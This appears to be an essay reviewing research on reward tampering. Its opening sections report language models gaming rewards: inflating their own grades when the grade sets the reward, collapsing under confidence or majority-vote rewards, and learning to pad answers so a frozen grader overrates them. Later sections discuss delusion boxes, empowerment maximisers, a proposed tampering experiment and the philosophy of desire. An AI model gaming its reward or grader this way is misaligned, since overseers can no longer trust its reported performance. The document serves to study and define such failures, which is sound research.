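The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the model's grade determined its reward. On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed low, at about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the Control condition. The average grade exceeded the external score by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. The models therefore overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when they gained nothing from it, and control of the reward explains roughly the other 0.37.

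Part of that 0.55 may come from the scale, because the external score, ROUGE, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and even a good summary can share few. The scores for film reviews and arithmetic don't have this problem. On those tasks the Honest models inflated their grades little or not at all, while the Selfgrade models inflated theirs by about 0.20 on film reviews.

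Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic and still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat good work and generous grading as separate sources of reward. But the answer doesn't affect the reward when the grade alone sets it, so Mistral may have kept an ability it already had rather than learned from the training.

These results don't settle Turner's dispute with Cohen and his co-authors. The models sampled high grades from the start, so policy-gradient updates could make those grades more common whether or not the models had any idea of reward. Africa and Ting warn that separating the grade from the reward might not be enough for a model that understands its situation, since it could inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, but their experiment doesn't test for this.

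### Confidence and agreement as rewards

A language model can also compute its reward from its own probabilities, without explicitly grading itself. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for self-certainty. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the whole answer. The model wrote seven solutions to each maths problem, and training made the more confident ones more probable.

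At first this works surprisingly well. These are the scores, in percent, of a model with 3 billion parameters after training on 7,500 maths problems:

| Test | Before training | Rewarded for confidence | Rewarded for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code outputs) | 23.6 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

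Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded agreement instead. Their model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and received a reward of 1 for every solution that ended in the most common answer. At its best, it was about twice as accurate as before training. But on the hardest of three problem sets, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model that learned from correct answers kept improving. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text and ended it with the same answer to almost every question, which earned the maximum reward because all 32 answers matched.

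He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why both the gains and the collapse occur. If p is the probability of the most common answer, one full update changes it to

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates are smaller, but He and colleagues prove that the probability still approaches 100% if every update raises it and the most common answer stays the same. Training therefore helps when the model's favorite answer is usually right and entrenches the error when it is wrong. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, it only became surer of its initial preference on 22 of them.

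He et al. tried five rewards based on confidence or agreement and varied the training settings. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings they tried led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. Models rewarded for the total probability of an answer collapsed into very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Those rewarded for low entropy collapsed into repetition. Runs that used self-certainty or majority voting as the reward got worse most slowly.

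*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that when models collapsed under certainty rewards on maths, they also got worse at coding and general knowledge. Models that collapsed under majority voting kept most of those abilities, perhaps because they had mainly learned to end their responses with the same wrong answer.

More exploration alone does not solve the problem. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration which treats all answers alike keeps their probabilities in the same order. It can keep a correct answer from disappearing, but it can't make that answer more likely than a wrong one that started ahead.

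#### Which part of the reward to freeze

Zhao and colleagues report that a model's confidence is hard to exploit if the grader changes along with the model. When they used a frozen copy of the original model as the grader, the trained model learned within about 100 steps to add a second, already-solved problem to its answers. The frozen copy gave these answers high scores, and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current model was the grader. Results from He and colleagues suggest that this stability may not last in longer training.

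Shafayat and colleagues found that training stayed stable when they fixed the answer key in advance. They had the original model vote once on every problem and used the winning answers as the key. Voting with the current model instead led to collapse.

The two results are compatible because the researchers froze the answers in one case and the grader in the other. The trained model can't change a stored answer, even a wrong one, and a single template can't match thousands of different answers. But a frozen grader scores any text it receives, so the trained model can find text that the grader overrates. Tian and colleagues' planners exploited errors in a fixed world model in much the same way.

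Shafayat and colleagues also delayed the collapse by training on the easiest third of the problems. They could also stop training at peak performance, which they could detect with correct answers for just 1% of the problems. Using those answers brings back a little of the outside checking that the method was supposed to avoid.

#### A prediction seeker made of text?

The collapsed models resemble the prediction-seeking agent, which sets its delusion box to output zeros so that it can always predict them. A language model reads its own output as it writes, so it can make its next input predictable too. One of the rewards He and colleagues tested is the average log probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. This is a log score for predicting its own output, and it is highest when the model always writes the same thing. The log score is proper, but that doesn't prevent this because the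 model controls the outcome as well as the forecast. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) observes that rewards for exploration mostly increase entropy, while rewards for confidence reduce it.

The comparison fails in two other ways. The prediction seeker shuts out a world it could have observed, whereas these language models have no sensors to tamper with and receive the maths problems unaltered. The prediction seeker also plans, using the box only after it has enough evidence that the box exists, while the language models drifted towards what they already tended to write.

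The prediction seeker stops learning but keeps what it knows, whereas a language model trained on confidence can lose knowledge. The training changes the same probabilities that hold the model's knowledge, so a correct answer it used to give three times in ten can disappear. The model is therefore more like the agent that raised its belief about a locked door to 99% without looking, except that the training program makes the change without the model choosing it.

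### The missing test of empowerment

We know of no experiment that offers an empowerment maximiser a delusion box. The noisy television tests curiosity, and the square in *AIXIjs* that lets an agent replace its rewards with an enormous number is meant to test ordinary reward seekers.

The closest thing is a mathematical example in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026). A machine has an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and keeping its display on. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display. If the display stays on, the agent can use buttons to choose the digit it shows, but the display gives no information about the alarm.

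The working display gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment every other step. If the agent inspects with probability s, its long-run average is (1 − s)/2 bits, so an empowerment maximiser never inspects. It chooses a display that responds to its actions over an answer it could not be sure of in any finite time without inspecting. An agent rewarded for information gain does inspect if it discounts later rewards. But the display does not replace the agent's other observations, so the agent can still see whether the alarm rings. Viteri and colleagues also calculated the best policies exactly rather than training agents.

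An agent that has to learn about its environment may never find the delusion box. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that earlier work on empowerment had given agents an accurate world model from the start. It found some promising evidence that a reward inspired by empowerment also encourages exploration, but called for more research. A test with a delusion box should therefore start some agents next to it, so that the experimenters can tell an agent that ignored the box from one that never found it.

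The open grid, where an agent has 5.93 bits of five-step empowerment, would suit the test. Suppose the experimenters add a console where four moves select a false location for the agent's position sensor. A console with 256 locations would give the agent at least 8 bits, while one with only 16, all within five steps' walk, would add no empowerment. An ideal empowerment maximiser would stay near the 256-location console but would have no reason to prefer the 16-location one to open ground.

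A second group of agents should receive a reward based on their true location in the simulator. These agents should have no reason to stay near either console. A console that accepts the same moves but does nothing would show whether agents stay there for some other reason, and one that displays random locations would show whether novelty attracts them.

An empowerment seeker gains from having the console even if it never uses it, so the experimenters would also need to record more than how often the agent forges its location. They could measure how long it stays within reach of the console and how much it gives up to stop someone from removing the console.

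Finally, the experimenters should compare the agent's estimate of its empowerment with its true control over its sensor and over its location, both calculated from the simulator. An estimate of 8 bits next to the large console would be correct for the sensor and wrong for the location, which would point to observation tampering. An estimate of 8 bits on open ground would mean the agent's model was wrong. To find out whether the agent had caused that error or merely benefited from it, they could retrain the model on data from a randomly moving agent and see whether the error disappeared.

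## What counts as tampering when there is no outside task

In the proposed test with the consoles, a false location is easy to recognise because the simulator stores the true one and the experimenters have decided that the position sensor should report it. But if an agent seeks only novelty or control, it may be that no one has decided what its sensors should report.

Everitt and colleagues' definition of input tampering relies on the link between observations and task-relevant features, and on how much the designers intended that link to vary. An agent without a task has no such features, so nothing fixes the range. Even researchers who study internally computed rewards tend to refer to a task. Metoyer compares a button that satisfies every need to a television under the agent's control, because both supply intrinsic reward without advancing the task. Africa and Ting describe wireheading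 as manipulating the measurement process instead of optimising the task.

A robot that seeks new views and control over what its camera shows could raise its reward by turning its head, building a telescope, taping a picture to its lens, playing a video game, or changing the number on a thermostat's display without changing the room's temperature. Most people would probably call the taped picture tampering, see nothing wrong with turning the head, and hesitate over at least one of the others.

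### What the designers intended

Designers usually have a reason for choosing an intrinsic reward, even without a task in mind. Suppose they want the robot to learn to control the building it is in. Turning its head and building a telescope both help with that, but taping a picture to the lens doesn't. The other two cases depend on details. A team that wants the robot to repair thermostats might be pleased that it has figured out how the display works.

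Armstrong's essay *Defining AI wireheading* builds this dependence into its definition of wireheading. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards some implicit goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that was meant to measure the goal and no longer does afterwards. Raising the reading is not wireheading if people really do want a high reading, for example because they have entered the agent in a contest for the highest game score.

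The essay's main example, an AI tasked with increasing air pressure, shows why the word "narrow" matters. The AI wireheads if it rigs the world's barometers, or if it builds a small dome around each one and pumps in air. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be terrible too, but Armstrong doesn't count it as wireheading, because the manipulation is as large as the goal. If the domes grew and merged until they covered the planet, there would be no exact point at which the wireheading stopped. A reader replied that few simple goals would make medium-sized domes the best plan, so such borderline cases may be rare.

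By this standard, the false thermostat display is a narrow channel if the goal concerns the air in the room. The video game is harder to classify. Armstrong discusses an agent that scored points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling through the same targets instead of finishing the course. He doubts that this is wireheading, because hitting targets is most of what the game contains. In a richer game such as SimCity, where the score is meant to reflect how well a whole city is run, going in circles for points would look much more like wireheading.

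A definition of tampering based only on the designers' intentions would also cover failures that involve no tampering. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, which its designers hope will make it explore. It soon finds that driving in circles earns the most reward. Its camera is accurate but its reward is poorly chosen, so Everitt and colleagues would call this behavior gaming. An agent that watches a noisy television is also gaming its reward, unless it changes how its observations relate to the world.

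A bigger problem is that the designers may have no opinion about a telescope they never imagined. Klyubin and colleagues also meant empowerment to apply to animals, which have no designers.

### What the sensors still carry

We could ignore purposes and count an act as tampering if it reduces the information that the robot's observations carry about the inner environment.

Suppose the robot faces a wall with five signal lights, each equally likely to be on or off, and the wall behind the robot has three. Looking at the five lights gives 5 bits of information. If the robot tapes a picture over one of them, it gets 4 bits. If it turns its head to the other wall, it gets only 3. So turning its head, which is harmless, loses more information than tampering does.

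In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues suggest defining the link more carefully, by changing a relevant feature of the world and seeing how this affects the input to the reward function. If someone turns up the heating and the number on the display stays at 21, the link is broken. But the number also has no effect on a robot that is looking the other way. Their definition separates these cases by the intended range, which we don't have when there is no outside task.

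This criterion also misses one of the clearest cases of tampering. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker can forge its reward and leave its other observations unchanged, so it loses no information about its surroundings. The criterion detects only the loss of such information, which affects their goal seeker and predictor. It would count falsifying the thermostat's display as tampering if the robot relied on that display to know the temperature, but not if the robot had its own thermometer, because then it would lose no information.

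### What another sensor would register

A third test is whether the robot's control would survive a change of sensors. If an engineer replaced the robot's camera with a new one in the same mount, the picture taped to the old lens would disappear. The new camera would still point where the robot has turned its head, and it would still show the game and the false temperature. The self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver would lose its false position if it got a receiver without the bug.

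Replacing the camera gives some odd results. A photograph on a stand in front of the lens stays in place, while one taped to the glass is removed with the old camera, although both have the same effect. A telescope on a tripod also stays, but the same lenses built into the old camera are removed with it.

The new camera also fails to detect the false display. We need a different kind of sensor for that, such as a thermometer, which responds to changes in the heating but not in the displayed number. But someone has to choose the thermometer, which means deciding that temperature is the relevant feature.

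We could avoid this choice by counting how many kinds of sensor would register the change. A warmer room affects thermometers, gas meters and melting ice, whereas a false number on a display affects little besides cameras pointed at it. This approach resembles Armstrong's idea of a narrow channel, and it makes tampering a matter of degree. But it would undervalue achievements such as correcting an error in a computer file, which may be important even though very few sensors would register it.

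Here is how the criteria apply to a robot whose designers want it to learn to control the building:

| What the robot does | Would the designers object? | Do its sensors carry less information about the building? | Would a new camera show the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns its head | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Builds a telescope | Probably not | Less about nearby things, more about distant ones | Yes, if the telescope is separate |
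| Tapes a picture to its lens | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plays a video game | Depends on the game's place in their plans | Yes, while the screen fills its view | Yes |
| Falsifies the thermostat display | Yes, if they care about temperature | Only if it has no other thermometer | Yes, but a thermometer would not |

Only the taped picture fails on every count. The designers can still do better than intuition, without naming a task, if they state what the reward was supposed to measure, such as knowledge of the inner environment or influence over it. An act is then tampering if it raises the measured reward by changing how observations relate to the world, without raising the stated quantity. A telescope can increase both the reward and the robot's knowledge, while a taped picture increases only the reward.

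But this still doesn't rule out the false display. If the robot can set the display to any of 32 numbers, it has 5 bits of influence over a real object in the building. A heater with 32 reliable settings would also give it 5 bits. Empowerment counts distinguishable results regardless of their importance, so the designers can rule out the display only by saying that temperature matters more, which means they have started to specify a task.

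### From using the box to wanting control

It is tempting to infer from an agent's use of a delusion box what the agent wants. For empowerment, the argument would go like this:

1. Whoever wants control would refuse control that is merely apparent.
2. An agent that maximises sensor-based empowerment accepts merely apparent control.
3. So this agent does not want control.

Ring and Orseau come close to this reasoning when they write that the agents that use the box are not inherently interested in the environment but "only in some inner value".

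The best-known support for the first premise is a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they desired, such as writing a great poem, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recounts. Someone who wants to write a great poem has a reason to stay out of the machine, because they would not actually write one inside it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* likens the difference between reward maximisers and agents with utility functions to the debate about this machine. Reducing Suffering's *how likely is wireheading* applies similar reasoning to artificial agents, though it calls its argument speculative. If an agent has goals about the external world and is clever enough, it may realise that, judging by its current beliefs, faking its reward would leave those goals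 less satisfied.

Philosophers mostly discuss the experience machine in connection with welfare, or what makes a life go well for someone. Many think it is a serious objection to the view that only pleasure matters, but not to the rival view that welfare consists in getting what one wants. Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the machine is a problem for one view, it is a problem for both. Their argument is about what is good for people, so someone could accept it and still think that a person who wants to write a real poem would refuse an imaginary one.

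The premise is too strong, as Hibbard's example of his dogs shows. He says he will act to avoid delusions that would keep him from knowing how the dogs are, yet he is happy to watch a film that he knows is make-believe. Everitt and colleagues cite virtual reality as a real-world example of input tampering, since people build headsets partly to fool their own reward functions. The two accounts are compatible, because a headset changes what its wearer sees but doesn't satisfy a desire about dogs unless the wearer forgets about the headset.

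People who want the real thing can accept an appearance as long as they don't take it as a substitute. The useful evidence of substitution is what an agent gives up for the appearance. The robot with five rewired buttons gives up 3 bits of control through a door for 5 bits of control over test pictures. Hibbard would presumably turn off the film if the dogs needed him. People sometimes make bad trades, such as taking a drug that ruins their health, and we don't conclude that they never wanted to be healthy. An ideal empowerment maximiser has only one objective and makes no such lapses, so its trades are stronger evidence.

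### Is the control merely apparent?

The second premise has a different problem. A display is part of the world, and an agent that can choose what the display shows really does control it. An agent with an 8-bit delusion box is correct when it computes 8 bits of empowerment over its observations. It also knows that the pictures come from its own program. As Ring and Orseau put it, from the agent's perspective "it is just doing its job". "Self-delusion" is therefore a misleading name for what it does.

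The agent's control would be only apparent if its model were wrong, as with the lever that works perfectly in the model but fails 40% of the time in the room. But an agent with that model believes the control is real, so choosing the lever doesn't show that it is indifferent to real control, just as accepting a forged banknote doesn't show that someone is indifferent to real money. An agent that chooses the box gets real control and knows what it is getting, so neither agent knowingly accepts false control. The exception is an agent that would deliberately overwrite its own table because it judges the future by the overwritten version.

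The delusion box shows only that the agent values control over the room just as a way of controlling its observations. We can say that it "doesn't want control" only if we mean control of the room.

Hibbard's 2013 note gives another reason to be careful with the comparison to wireheading. The comparison is exact only for agents with a reward signal, so his claim that model-based utility avoids wireheading depends on accepting the delusion box as the right way to extend the idea of wireheading to other agents. For an empowerment maximiser, the nearest counterpart to the rat's electrode would be overwriting the number the formula returns, whereas the delusion box changes the facts the formula measures and leaves the formula itself intact.

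The note also compares wireheading to drug use. Hibbard says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his world model predicts that he would stop caring about his health and the people close to him. This is a good reason to avoid something that will change one's motives, but less clearly a reason to avoid a delusion box, which can change an agent's observations without changing its utility function.

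### Curiosity and concern

Whether an agent uses the delusion box doesn't prove whether it cares about the world. Ring and Orseau describe the knowledge seeker as interested in every part of its environment, especially the complex part beyond the box. But its utility, −ρ(h), is also internal to the agent, and it looks outside the box because doing so raises that utility more than a predictable box can.

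Concern for the world must come from some mechanism, in people as well as machines, so an agent that follows a formula could still care about the world. Whether it does depends on what the formula makes it pursue. Suppose an information seeker thinks a dog is equally likely to be healthy or ill. A visit to the vet would give it 1 bit of information whatever the result. It would have no preference for a healthy dog and no further use for the answer once it was certain, whereas Hibbard would still want to look after the dog.

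We can separate these attitudes by giving each agent one last choice before it permanently loses its sensors. Suppose it can leave the heating on or off in a cold kitchen where the dogs are sleeping:

- The information seeker has no preference, because it will learn nothing more in either case.
- The sensor-based empowerment maximiser has no preference, because without sensors its empowerment will be zero.
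- An agent that values influence over the inner environment has no direct interest in the temperature. If it will still be able to move, though, it would prefer to unlock the kitchen door first.
- An agent with Hibbard's kind of utility function, defined over the dogs' health, leaves the heating on.

The answer here is the same for the first two agents, although one would refuse a predictable delusion box and the other would guard it.

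### Does pursuing something mean wanting it?

On the most common theory of desire, wanting something is being disposed to bring it about. The sensor-based agent would then want a high capacity to control its observations. In a well-known objection, discussed in Pober (2024), *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The man has the disposition, yet he doesn't seem to want the radios on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant of the theory on which a desire is a state with the function of producing actions, whether or not it disposes the agent to act. If an agent gets its functions from its designers, one built to control a building might want to control the building even while it guards a delusion box. Its desire would be malfunctioning,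 and we would again have to ask what the designers intended.

According to Nomy Arpaly and Tim Schroeder's theory, which Pober explains and revises, someone wants a thing if their brain treats it as a reward, meaning that the thing triggers a particular kind of learning. In this learning, the brain uses the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it received to update its expectations. By this standard, the block-world agent that built stairs wanted nothing, because it computed its empowerment from a fixed model and learned nothing from the result. The conclusion that it doesn't want control would be true, but for a reason unrelated to delusion boxes.

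For agents that do learn from reward, the theory leaves open what the reward is. One of Arpaly and Schroeder's examples is Juan, an inexperienced dancer whose partner smiles after he makes a correct step. The reward may be the smile itself or what it signifies, such as her approval. Similarly, a robot that learns from a thermostat reading could come to want either the number or the warmth. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that an idealised agent can never settle such a question from its observations, because none of them could refute the hypothesis that the signal itself is the reward.

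Pober's revision identifies desires with what the reward system expects to be rewarding, rather than what it finds rewarding when it receives it. His example is Marge, who is sure she will hate frog legs until she tries them and loves them. If a learning agent has never come across a delusion box but would get a high reward from one, the original theory implies that it may already want the box, while Pober's implies that it doesn't until it has learned to expect the reward.

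In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that if people's reward were simply an innate signal, the best life would consist of wireheading, or pressing a button that produces the signal. But people regard similar behaviour, such as compulsive scrolling, as a problem and can resist it on reflection. If reward were instead the satisfaction of acquired goals, we would have to explain how people learned those goals without already having something to aim for.

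He answers that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, just as retinal signals are evidence about distance. The mind uses the signals to estimate this quantity and tries to increase the quantity itself. An artificially produced signal is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. A rational agent of this kind wouldn't wirehead, because doing so would create misleading evidence about the quantity it is trying to increase. The signals still have to be right on average. If healthy eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar, the agent won't learn the true values.

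The sensor-based empowerment maximiser treats its score as the target, not as evidence of anything else, so it is not an agent of this kind. Its designers could have it treat control over its observations as evidence of control over the inner environment. It would then discount the 8 bits that it can trace to the delusion box. But the designers themselves would have to specify what the score is evidence of and how to interpret it. In people, according to a University of Michigan summary of de Font-Reaulx's work, evolution has plausibly tuned the mind to interpret such signals in ways that steer us towards what is good for us.
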